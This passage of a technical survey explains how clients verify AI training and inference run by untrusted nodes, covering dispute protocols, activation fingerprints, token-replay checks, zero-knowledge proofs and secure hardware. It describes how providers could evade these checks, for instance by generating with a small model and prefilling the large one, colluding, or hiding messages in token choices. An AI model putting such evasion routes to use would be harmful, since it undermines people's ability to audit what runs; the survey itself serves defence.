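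Srivastava and colleagues use a simpler version of the same search. An auditor repeats the training and, if the result differs, compares fingerprints with the trainer at the midpoint, then at the midpoint of the half that contains the disagreement, and so on. For 8,000 steps this takes 13 rounds, compared with three in the example above, but each round needs only one fingerprint from each side. The search stops at a training step or a longer interval, which a judge then has to repeat in full. Under their rules, whoever misses the deadline for answering fails the audit. Any such system needs a rule like this, because a cheat could otherwise avoid losing by staying silent. The deadline must leave enough time for the reruns, or an honest node with a poor connection could lose by default.

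### What the guarantee costs, and when it fails

If at least one node is honest, Verde's referee will accept that node's result and show that any differing result is wrong. A false result that differs by one bit in one step starts a dispute, just as a wholly fabricated one does. Verde therefore catches a saboteur who falsifies a single step, whereas a spot check of 1% of the steps would miss that step 99 times out of 100.

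To get this guarantee, the client has to pay for the job at least twice, and making the work reproducible adds to the cost of both copies. Arun and colleagues measured an overhead of 67% for training, which brings two copies to about 3.3 times the cost of one ordinary run. They expect the total to stay below ten times, compared with 10,000 times or more for cryptographic proofs. Gensyn later measured a larger slowdown for OPEN-1B, at which two copies would cost 10 to 14 times as much as optimised training. Only nodes with identical hardware and deterministic kernels could get close to the minimum, at about 2.0 to 2.2 times. Disputes add little, because the nodes repeat only a few per cent of the work, and only if they disagree.

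A client can also have the second node repeat a random sample of the work and call in the referee if the results differ. This takes much less computation than running two full copies, and the referee protects each side against false accusations by the other. But errors outside the sample go undetected, so the chance of catching a bad result is still the one given by the spot-check formula.

Every node that repeats the work needs the weights and the training data. This isn't a problem for an open project like OPEN-1B, which publishes both. But Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a secret model could use only auditors it trusted with the weights. A hospital might not be allowed to send its records to a second node.

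The guarantee fails if all the nodes are dishonest. If they return the same false result, the fingerprints match, no dispute begins, and the referee never checks the work. If they return different false results, the referee rules out all but one and accepts it, though it is also false. Nodes can also fail together without colluding. Arun and colleagues mention nodes that rent their machines from the same data centre, where one fault or intruder could affect them all.

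In an open network, the colluding nodes may all belong to one person. Suppose someone controls a tenth of a large network, and the client picks two nodes at random for each job. Both will belong to that person in about one job in 100. A saboteur who cheats only on those jobs will never face a dispute. If a training run consists of 300 such jobs, the chance of controlling both nodes at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Using three nodes for each job reduces the chance of controlling all of them at least once to about 26%, but requires 50% more computation.

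## Checking answers from a model that strangers run

Many people pay for a model's answers without ever training one. A company or network selling those answers can save money by running something cheaper under the same name. It might use a smaller model, or quantise the right one, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) also warn in *TOPLOC* that providers may add hidden instructions before the user's question, for example to promote a product.

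Such differences are common. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a test by Gao and colleagues of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. The output of 11 was statistically incompatible with the published weights. Bugs and unusual settings can also change the output, so this doesn't prove fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen. It went undetected for weeks, even though some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

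A verifier can rarely detect a substituted model from a single answer. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so even the right model words its answer differently each time. Answers can still vary with the randomness turned off, because machines running the right model round numbers differently. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, always picking the most likely token, gave 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of one prompt. Slightly altered models also often pick the same token as the original more than 95% of the time. The verifier therefore needs either a lot of text or evidence more precise than text.

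### Why checking takes less work than answering

A node generates an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chip must read the model's weights from memory again, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. The verifier already has the finished answer, so it can run the question and answer through the model together and get the activations and predictions for every position in one pass. Each weight it reads is then used for hundreds of tokens. Engineers call this pass prefill, and servers already use it to process a user's prompt.

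According to Karvonen and colleagues, prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) claim a much larger advantage in *VeriLLM*, where checking takes about 1% as much computation as answering. Their formula for this divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer. But the verifier has to process the answer too, and the formula gives 80% for their own test, which had a prompt of 512 tokens and an answer of 128. Their timings are more useful. The node took 1,278 milliseconds to answer, and the verifier took 33 milliseconds to check, or 2.6% as long. Batching may explain part of the gap between the two groups' figures, since a busy server generates answers for many users at once and so spends less time per token reading from memory.

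### Fingerprints of the activations

TOPLOC, a method from Prime Intellect, has the node save a compact record of its activations while it answers. Unlike an ordinary hash, this record must change only slightly when the activations change slightly.

Every 32 tokens, the node selects the 128 last-layer activations with the largest absolute values. Rounding affects large activations least. In 2,000 runs of Llama 3.1 8B, Ong and colleagues compared the exponent, the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size. The exponent matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

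The node calculates a polynomial that gives the right value at each of the 128 positions. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through 128 points, so the node needs to store only its 128 coefficients, at two bytes each. Two more bytes for the divisor bring the total to 258. The node uses whole-number arithmetic with remainders, so the polynomial itself adds no rounding errors. Storing each value with its position would take six bytes per activation, four of them for the position.

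Storing every activation for 32 tokens of the same model would take 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 262 kilobytes, so the claimed thousandfold reduction is correct. Nearly all of it comes from keeping one activation in 1,024, and the polynomial only removes the need to store positions.

To check the answer, the verifier runs the claimed model on the claimed prompt and the finished text, finds its own 128 largest activations, and evaluates the node's polynomial at their positions. If the node ran the same model, most values should agree closely. At a position that the node didn't select, the polynomial gives an essentially arbitrary number. The verifier rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

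Ong and colleagues tested 8- to 10-billion-parameter models on one A100 and on one or two RTX 4090s, with several implementations of attention. They also tried hidden prompts and wrong models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

| What the verifier compared | Differing exponents, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Same model, different GPUs | at most 20 |
| Same model, different attention programs | at most 28 |
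| *Limit for acceptance* | *38* |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | at least 67 |
| Longer hidden instructions | at least 74 |
| A different model | at least 125 |

There were no false alarms and no missed substitutions. Creating the record added 0.26 milliseconds per token in a test with a 13-billion-parameter model. But Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing these same error statistics, so the perfect score shows that good limits exist for this data and is weaker evidence that they would work on new data. They also say that 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model are hard to tell apart unless the node and the verifier use the same hardware and software.

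Karvonen and colleagues compared TOPLOC with a method of their own and concluded that TOPLOC's single limit for all models fails to catch quantisation. When they trained a separate classifier for each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints revealed an 8-bit cache (the stored results for earlier tokens, kept to avoid recomputing them). This took between 0.6 and 32 bytes per token, depending on the model and on whether the GPUs matched. So the fingerprints contain enough information, and the weakness is the fixed limit. Their own fingerprint, Activation-DiFR, stores random combinations of all the activations, while TOPLOC stores only the largest ones. Activation-DiFR needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC and could identify 4-bit weights from two tokens.

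Neither fingerprint shows which model wrote the text. A node can use a small model to write the answer, run the large model over it in one pass, and save the large model's genuine activations. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. Prefill is fast, so both checking an answer and cheating this way take little compute.

### Replaying the random choices

Karvonen and colleagues closed this gap with Token-DiFR, which checks how the node picked each token. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Most serving software then adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called a seed. If the user and the node agree on a seed, the verifier can recreate the random numbers and work out which token the node should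 have picked.

For each position, the verifier calculates

score = (ℓᵥ + T × gᵥ) − (ℓ꜀ + T × g꜀)

Here v is the token the verifier would have picked, c is the token the node claims, ℓ is a logit, g is the random number for that token, and T is the temperature, which controls how much randomness matters. The verifier uses its own logits for both tokens. The score is 0 when the tokens match, which happens for over 98% of tokens from an honest node.

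Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "river", 7.29 for "stream" and 4.10 for "bank". A node that reports "stream" gets a score of 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. A node that reports "bank" gets 3.21, which is suspicious. If the verifier's settings rule out a token, its score would be infinite, so the verifier uses a fixed maximum instead.

A single score proves little, so the verifier averages many. Karvonen and colleagues used a statistic called AUC to measure how well these averages separated faulty setups from honest ones. AUC is the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty setup scores higher than a batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The hardest of their three models was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The table gives the smallest batch size they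 tested that reached an AUC of 0.999. The last column uses a stricter version of AUC that counts only thresholds with a false alarm rate of at most 1%.

| Fault | Tokens needed | Tokens needed, false alarms at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 100 | 300 |
| 4-bit weights | 300 | 1,000 |
| 8-bit cache | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | not reached at 10,000 | not reached at 10,000 |

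The advertised figure of 300 tokens for 4-bit weights therefore applies only to the more lenient measure. The table allows for honest nodes with different GPUs. When the node and verifier had the same GPUs and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault.

A simpler check needs no seed and measures the probability that the verifier's model assigns to each token. It needs five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantisation, and a cheat can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until its tokens were as probable, on average, as the original model's. The simpler check then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected the quantised model.

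Few services let users set a seed in a way that outsiders can reproduce. But sampling at temperature zero uses no random numbers, so anyone with the weights can test a live service. Karvonen and colleagues did this in November 2025 with five providers of Llama 3.1 8B, using about half a million tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit original. SiliconFlow's resembled an 8-bit version, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format that probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could also serve the right model only at temperature zero, where it expects tests.

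### Setting the threshold

Any check that tolerates noise from honest machines needs a threshold, and the evidence for that threshold can seem stronger than it is. In TOPLOC's data, any threshold from 28 to 66 differing exponents would have given no errors. But the hardware tests covered only 1,200 honest answers, 400 from each of three models. If the true false-alarm rate were 0.25%, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 1,200 answers (0.9975¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and a network that checked a million honest answers would reject about 2,500 of them. TOPLOC repeated the test on nine pairings of hardware, but it used the same prompts each time, so the repeats add less evidence than tests on new prompts would.

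A network that confiscates a deposit after every failed check needs a much lower rate of false alarms. A 512-token answer has 17 fingerprints, including one for the prompt. If one bad fingerprint is enough to reject an answer, each fingerprint can fail by accident only about once in 17 million times to keep false alarms to one per million answers.

A higher limit reduces false alarms but lets larger changes through. Under TOPLOC's limit, a change goes undetected if it alters no more than 38 of the 128 exponents and keeps the other digits close. Ong and colleagues admit that small amounts of extra training and minor edits to the prompt might pass.

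With Token-DiFR the verifier can average over more tokens, so the smallest change it can detect depends on how much text it checks. For Llama 3.1 8B, honest scores average close to 0, with a standard deviation of 0.04 per token. The average over n tokens then has a standard deviation of 0.04/√n, or 0.0018 for an answer of 500 tokens. If these averages followed a bell curve, one honest answer in a million would land more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean. The threshold should therefore be

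4.75 × 0.04 / √500 = 0.0085

above the honest mean. Llama's average score with 4-bit weights is about 0.04, so nearly all such answers would fail. With an 8-bit cache it's about 0.01, only just over the threshold, and many answers would slip through. A change that raises the average by less than 0.0085 would pass more often than not. Checking four times as many tokens halves that figure.

Honest scores don't follow a bell curve, though. About one honest token in 100,000 scores above 4.28, and one such token raises the average of a 500-token answer by nearly 0.0086, enough to make the answer fail the check. This would happen in about one honest answer in 200, so a threshold designed for one false alarm per million answers would produce about 5,000. Infinite scores are a bigger problem because nearly one in five honest answers contains one.

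This is why the verifier has to cap the scores. Karvonen and colleagues found that a cap at the 99.9th percentile of honest tokens' scores, about 0.12 for this model, generally works well for detecting quantisation. A good cap can reduce the number of tokens needed more than fivefold. But a low cap hides rare, large errors, such as a sampler that picks a token blindly one time in a hundred, so the researchers recommend running several versions of the check side by side.

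The network can also wait for several failures before it punishes anyone. Suppose 0.25% of honest answers fail and the verifier checks 20 answers from each node. If it acts only after three failures, it will wrongly accuse about two in every 100,000 honest nodes, while a node that always runs the wrong model will probably fail nearly every check. The estimate for honest nodes assumes that their failures are independent, but they aren't if a node's unusual hardware makes all its answers a little noisy.

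### Checking for identical bits

A tolerance could also let a determined cheat hide messages in the choice between two acceptable tokens or do undeclared work. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that verifiers often don't need a tolerance. He ran two widely used serving programs, unmodified, on rented Nvidia GPUs, and each produced identical bits whenever the type of GPU, software versions, number format, division of work and batch size were the same. The exceptions were a few programs for integer-quantised models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive.

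Batch size, the number of requests the server handles together, is the only one of these conditions that changes while a server runs. The content of the other requests made no difference in Cankaya's tests, so a node would have to log only one extra number for each pass. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the results of four types of Nvidia GPU on an ordinary processor. His program reproduced a full pass through a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, whereas Hawkeye can only simulate matrix products.

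An exact check needs no threshold, but it probably loses much of the verifier's speed advantage. Cankaya found that processing a text in one pass produces different rounding from generating it token by token. To get identical bits, the verifier would therefore have to repeat the node's computation in the same small steps. That may be acceptable for occasional checks, or where even a small hidden deviation matters.

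### Who can check, and what they miss

All these methods require the verifier to run the claimed model, so it needs the weights and enough hardware. Anyone can get the weights of an open model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an auditing framework that compares the provider's logits with those of the full-precision model. It also covers providers that bill for tokens they never generated. The paper leaves mixture-of-experts models out of its substitution tests because the larger ones cost too much to run. For a closed model, only the company and auditors it trusts can run these checks. Everyone else has to rely on cryptographic proofs, secure hardware, or the text alone.

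Text-only audits need no help from the provider, but they are much less sensitive. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a simple text classifier on quantised versions of Llama 3. The classifier identified 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the 70-billion-parameter model almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 8-billion-parameter one. Another text-only audit, *API-TAIL* (2026), looks for substitution through the likelihood of the tokens an API returns.

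As with training steps, checking a random sample of answers soon exposes a node that always runs the wrong model but can easily miss one that cheats rarely. Averaging scores over a batch also makes rare cheating harder to detect. If one answer in a batch of 20 comes from a 4-bit model, the average score rises only a twentieth as much as if all 20 did. Even a perfect match shows only that the node ran the same model the verifier has, which may not be the one tested for safety.

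### When the verifiers are strangers too

In an open network, the verifier may be another stranger, who could approve every answer without looking. VeriLLM, developed mainly at the company Gradient, makes verifiers show that they did the work:

1. A public lottery, whose draws anyone can check, picks one node to answer and several to verify.
2. The answering node publishes and signs a Merkle root of its activations.
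3. Each verifier runs the model over the finished answer and commits to its own activations before it sees the node's.
4. The lottery then picks some positions. Everyone reveals the values there, and a smart contract compares them within a tolerance. Those whose values don't match can lose their deposits.

A lazy verifier can't copy the node's values in time or predict which positions the lottery will pick. If each invented value has a 10% chance of falling outside the tolerance, checking 66 positions catches the verifier 99.9% of the time.

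Wang and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, running it on an RTX 5090 and checking it on an Apple M4. Of 3,584 activations, 1,240 matched exactly when the node ran the original model, but only 29 did when it ran a quantised version. They report that verification takes 0.78% of inference time, but their own timings add up to 3.5% of the total for each request. Three verifiers working in parallel would use about 8% as much machine time as producing the answer. The blockchain fee is about $0.004 per verification. At $3 per million tokens, the 640 tokens in their test would cost $0.002, so verifying every answer separately would cost more than the answers.

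The system assumes that most verifiers across the network are honest, although it can survive a dishonest majority in some of the small committees it draws. A node whose answer a committee rejects can appeal to a larger one, but a node won't appeal when a committee approves its false answer. Suppose one person controls a tenth of a large network and each committee has three members. For about 2,800 answers in a million, that person will control both the answering node and at least two of the three verifiers. In most of these cases the remaining verifier is honest and could still submit a cryptographic proof of the error, which takes much more computation, but in about 100 of them there is no honest verifier.

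### When the answering model is split

TOPLOC checks only the last layer's activations. If several nodes each hold a slice of the model, a mismatch shows that something went wrong but not where, and the verifier needs every slice to detect it. VeriLLM instead records the activations at every boundary between slices. The node that produced the activations signs their Merkle root, as does the scheduler that passes them on, so neither can later blame the other for a change.

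To check the fourth slice, a verifier takes the recorded output of the third as input, runs only the fourth slice's layers, and compares the result with the output the node reported. It needs only that slice's weights. Different verifiers can check all the slices at once, and a mismatch points to one node. Small numerical differences between honest runs don't build up from slice to slice, because each check starts from recorded numbers. Splitting a model by layers doesn't add such differences, at least on identical chips. Cankaya spread a Mistral model over one, two and four A100s and got bit-identical results each time.

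This checking adds a lot of network traffic. With 3,584 activations per token at two bytes each, the record for a 640-token exchange is about 4.6 megabytes at each boundary. Most verifiers need two of these records, one as input and one for comparison. Sending both over a 100-megabit connection takes about 0.7 seconds, about twenty times as long as the 33 milliseconds of computation.

Each slice also has its own tolerance, so someone who controls several slices could deviate slightly in each, and it's unclear how far these deviations could add up. The last slice needs an extra check because its node picks the token. VeriLLM compares the reported token with the most likely one, which works only if the node always picks the most likely token. If the node samples at random, the verifier of that slice also needs the seed, as in Token-DiFR.

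## Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

The checks described so far all need an honest party who has the weights and enough hardware to repeat the work. Two methods avoid this repetition. In the first, a node attaches a cryptographic proof to its result, which anyone can check on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. In the second, the node's chip shields the program from the machine's owner and signs a statement identifying the program it is running. Producing a proof still takes dozens of times as much computation as the original work. Secure chips slow the work by only a few per cent when well configured, but the verifier has to trust the manufacturer and anyone who could physically tamper with the machine.

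### From a model to a set of equations

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In machine learning, the statement usually has a public part and a private part, as Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*. For a model's answer, the question and answer are public and the weights are private. The node proves that it knows weights that match a published commitment and produce this answer from this question. The same technique can show that a model achieved a reported test score, or that a training step followed the agreed procedure.

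The node first writes the model's computation as equations between whole numbers. Proof systems work in a finite field, so they add and multiply whole numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. A matrix product already consists of additions and multiplications, but rounding doesn't, so the node has to supply extra numbers. To round 4,750 down to a multiple of 256, it supplies the quotient 18 and the remainder 142. The proof must show that 4,750 = 18 × 256 + 142 and that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. To show that the remainder is in this range, the node looks it up in a public table of allowed values. It also uses tables for functions such as the exponentials in attention.

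Next, the node commits to the weights and to the intermediate numbers. One commitment to the weights can serve for many proofs.

Finally, the node proves that the equations hold, without making the verifier recalculate them all. A simple check of a matrix product, known as Freivalds' algorithm, gives the idea. Suppose the node claims that A × B = C. The verifier picks a random list of numbers r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C × r. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (2, 3):

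A × (B × r) = A × (28, 38) = (104, 236)

C × r = (104, 236)

If the node had reported 51 instead of 50, the second line would be (104, 239) and the check would fail. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the check takes about 5,500 times fewer multiplications than the full product. With arithmetic modulo a prime p, an incorrect C passes with probability at most 1/p.

Real systems also spare the verifier from handling the matrices at all. Many use the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about one random point. They work backwards from the answer through the layers until only a claim about the committed numbers remains, which the node proves by opening the commitment at that point. The node computes the random numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it can't pick convenient ones, and the verifier doesn't have to be online to choose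 them.

### Whole numbers instead of floating-point numbers

The matrix check works only if addition is exact. With floating-point numbers, the two sides of the comparison round differently, so an honest node could fail. Most systems therefore prove a fixed-point approximation of the model, which uses only whole numbers. For example, a program might store 1.375 as 352, in units of 1/256.

This makes the proved model slightly different from the one GPUs normally run. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) measured the difference for a proof system from the company MoonMath.ai. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, assigns the highest probability to the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a standard set of Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. The loss seems smaller in practical use.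 The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, uses a whole-number version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference against this version, and none matched its preferred token at every position. A provider therefore can't run the ordinary model and prove its answers afterwards with the whole-number one. It has to serve the whole-number version, and safety testers should test that version as well.

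Whole numbers also cause a problem. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, and a false sum of 2,130,706,438 leaves the same remainder when divided by it as a correct sum of 5. A proof system that checked only remainders would accept the false sum. Sums in a large model can come close to this size, since 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can add up to more than 500 million. Solberg's system therefore also proves limits on the numbers in every equation. Older systems such as zkLLM avoid the problem by using much larger primes, but this makes the arithmetic slower.

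Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove answers from unmodified serving software in its usual floating-point formats. A proof for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song is an independent researcher and says part of the zero-knowledge argument is still open, so it is too early to rely on the claim.

### What a proof costs

A GPU discards most intermediate numbers as soon as it has used them, but a node making a proof must account for all of them. For Qwen2.5-32B processing one text of 16,384 tokens, Sable must commit to about 600 billion numbers and handle 700 billion table lookups. These don't fit in memory, so Sable goes through the model twice, one layer at a time, and recalculates what it can't store. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also identifies making the proof, rather than checking it, as the bottleneck. It adds that speeding up one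 part of the job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the total time.

Proving has nevertheless become much faster since 2024:

| System | Model | Covered by one proof | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | one inference | about an hour |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | one pass | under 15 minutes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | one inference | about 22 seconds, without a GPU |
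| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | 1,024 tokens | 58.8 seconds alone, about 9 seconds each in batches |

Sable and FlashProve each ran on a single GPU. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. The 58.8-second figure for FlashProve is second-hand, from *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a rival method. The 9-second figure is derived from the 110 tokens per second reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

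Proving an answer with either new system still takes far more computation than producing it. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens through Sable's own serving program. Solberg gives a price of 6.4 cents for a proof of 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million tokens. For FlashProve, Help Net Security reports an overhead of 72 times on average and 94 times at the heaviest load. Those figures compare proving with prompt processing, which is several times faster than generating text. Compared with generation, the overhead might be closer to 15 to 30 times.

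Checking a proof takes less work than generating it, but it isn't instant. A FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 21 seconds to check on one processor thread. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 141 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check.

The two systems also prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only one token, the most likely one after a window of 1,024. Solberg notes that an optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard, but that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling and accepts a shortened reply as a complete one. Sable covers all of these, but it isn't zero-knowledge, so each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. FlashProve hides the weights, and its designers verified the protocol's security arguments with Lean, a program that checks mathematical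 proofs. That verification doesn't automatically extend to the faster checking program that most people would use.

Some published proving times are projections. *NanoZK* (2026) gives about two minutes for a proof of GPT-2 spread over 12 workers, but this figure is based on measurements of much smaller layers on ordinary processors. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers proofs of training, adds up timings of individual operations on made-up data and reports no timing for a complete run.

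### Faster checks that give up certainty

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small part of the computation. The node runs the model and publishes a Merkle root of all the activations. The verifier then picks one random number from the output layer and asks for the activations that fed into it. It checks whether

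a = φ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ)

where a is the chosen activation, a₁ to aₙ are the ones that fed into it, w₁ to wₙ are the weights of the genuine model and φ is a fixed function. Next it picks one of those inputs at random and repeats the check, and so on back to the original question.

Following a path matters because checks on isolated activations often fail to expose a wrong model. Anchuri and colleagues found that discrepancies usually appear only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would probably pass. A path also links the output to the question, which the node can't change.

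The verifier gives up exact correctness for this speed. The security argument covers a node that substitutes a model that behaves very differently, which doesn't obviously include a lightly quantised copy of the right one. The argument rests on experiments with an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, in which the test never missed a very different model and three deliberate attempts to forge activations failed. But if a cheating node could get a useful false answer by breaking one equation in a layer of 4,096 activations, a single random path would miss it 4,095 times in 4,096. Anchuri and colleagues conjecture that such forgeries are hard to construct, but haven't proved it. The method also reveals the activations and weights it checks, so it isn't zero-knowledge. It suits a service that answers many questions and loses money when the verifier catches it cheating.

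*Maverick* (unrelated to the Llama model of that name) replaces proofs with checks by the client. The client stores projections of the model's weights in advance. It then delegates the large multiplications to the server and uses the projections to check the results, much as in the matrix example above. For Llama 4, the client needs 3.3 gigabytes, compared with about 400 for the weights, and the server does no extra work. But the client has to take part in the whole computation, and its checks wouldn't convince anyone else because they rely on its own secret random numbers.

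### Random challenges during a training run

Proofs of training are further behind. VeriLoRA, a 2026 system, needs about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one step of fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model, even though this kind of fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take 290 days. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that proving a large training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving a small random sample of the run instead and keeping the trainer from preparing for it. Their proposal, which nobody has built yet, is for a company that trains one large model in a data centre.

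Before training, the company publishes a commitment to its plan:

H( H(plan) ∥ root of the training data ∥ root of the starting weights )

H is a hash function, ∥ joins items end to end, and the roots are Merkle roots. The plan fully specifies one training step, including the layers, number formats, order of additions and division of work among machines. Outsiders see only its fingerprint, so the model's design stays secret. The auditor picks random documents from the committed data, and the company must prove that it ran one full training step on them. This ties the plan to a computation the company couldn't have prepared.

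During training, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the company publishes the hashes in a running record. In the paper's example, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, this means hashing about 35 gigabytes per step.

A consistent record could still describe a run that never happened, so the proposal adds an independent check. The auditor attaches a device to the network cables between servers, and the device hashes the traffic as it passes. The company must later show that the numbers in its record also appear in the recorded traffic. A network card that signs the traffic it handles would be easier to install but would protect less well against a well-funded cheater. Neither device captures traffic between GPUs in the same server.

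The auditor commits to a random seed before training and reveals it only after the company's record is fixed. The seed determines which steps, layers and numbers the company has to prove. The company loads the stored weights, reruns the challenged part on a GPU, and makes a zero-knowledge proof that the results match the published fingerprints and that each chosen number follows from its inputs. Unlike Sable's, this proof would cover the GPU's actual floating-point arithmetic, including rounding. That would take an estimated 90 equations for each multiplication and addition.

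For each matrix product, the auditor checks 4,605 random entries. If at least 1% of the entries are false, the probability of missing all of them is at most about 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.1% are false, the probability is about 1%. The auditor would almost always miss a single false entry among the 33.6 million in one of the example's matrices.

The sample of steps is small too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest about 10,600 challenges over 100,000 steps, but only ten of those challenges would cover a complete step. Even if every challenge examined the right part of its step, a trainer who falsified one step would go undetected about nine times in ten.

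The scheme works better against large deviations, such as using far more computation than declared. Each proof can include a running total of arithmetic operations, and the proof fails if the total exceeds a limit set in advance. If a company trains on twice as much text as it committed to, half of the text is outside the committed set, and seven random checks of the training inputs would find some of it with a probability of 1 − 2⁻⁷, or about 99%. If the company used only 10% more text, reaching the same probability would require 49 checks.

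Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2–10% to the cost of training, and most of that figure hasn't been measured at the scale they have in mind:

| Item | Added cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the GPUs deterministic | 1.6–8.2% | measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | estimate for an optimised program; a simpler one adds 1.6–3.3% |
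| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% | estimate |
| Making the proofs | about 0.33% | estimate from an assumed proving speed |

With the simpler hashing program, the total would be roughly 3–12%. The storage estimate allows 81 terabytes for the weights from the last 100 steps. To answer a challenge about an older step, the company would have to keep many more weights or replay training from a checkpoint.

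The proving estimate also looks optimistic. It gives about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and a cost of $14,000 to prove one complete step, but it is based on only 2,048 tokens of text. Each step of such a run would process about 156 million tokens, according to the paper's figures for computation and steps. The gradients combine contributions from all of these tokens, so proving the whole step would need more work or another layer of sampling.

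The new proposal's figure is 2–10% because it covers only a tiny sample of the training computation, not because it has a faster way of proving the same thing. Baker and colleagues' figure of 500,000 times is for proving the training computation itself. Even at the optimistic $14,000 per step, proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, fourteen times the assumed training budget.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working version could be ready in about three years. The riskiest part is the proof of the backward pass, which nobody has demonstrated for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Their first target is only a million parameters. Faulty chips are another difficulty, because a run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 undetected hardware errors, which an auditor would have to distinguish from deliberate changes.

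The proposal doesn't yet cover training across several data centres, which is the hardest kind to verify. It assumes that the auditor can watch every link between servers, but a decentralised run uses internet connections that belong to many people. It also doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, where the choice of sub-networks depends on each token, or reinforcement learning, where the model produces part of its own training data, although many leading models use both.

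### Isolation and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a chip that keeps a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine. Even an operating system controlled by the machine's owner or an intruder can't read or change what happens inside. The verifier can then rely on the hardware to run the agreed program instead of checking the arithmetic.

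Attestation lets the verifier check which program a chip is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and vouches for the matching public key. When a program starts, the chip hashes it. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash. If the signature is valid and the hash matches a program the verifier has examined, a genuine chip has recently loaded that program.

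The signature doesn't show that the program is free of errors or that the data is what its owner says. The verifier must also check that the answer or gradient it received came from inside the protected area, for instance by having the program sign its outputs with a key that the attestation covers. If the program sends work to an unprotected GPU, the signature doesn't show what the GPU did.

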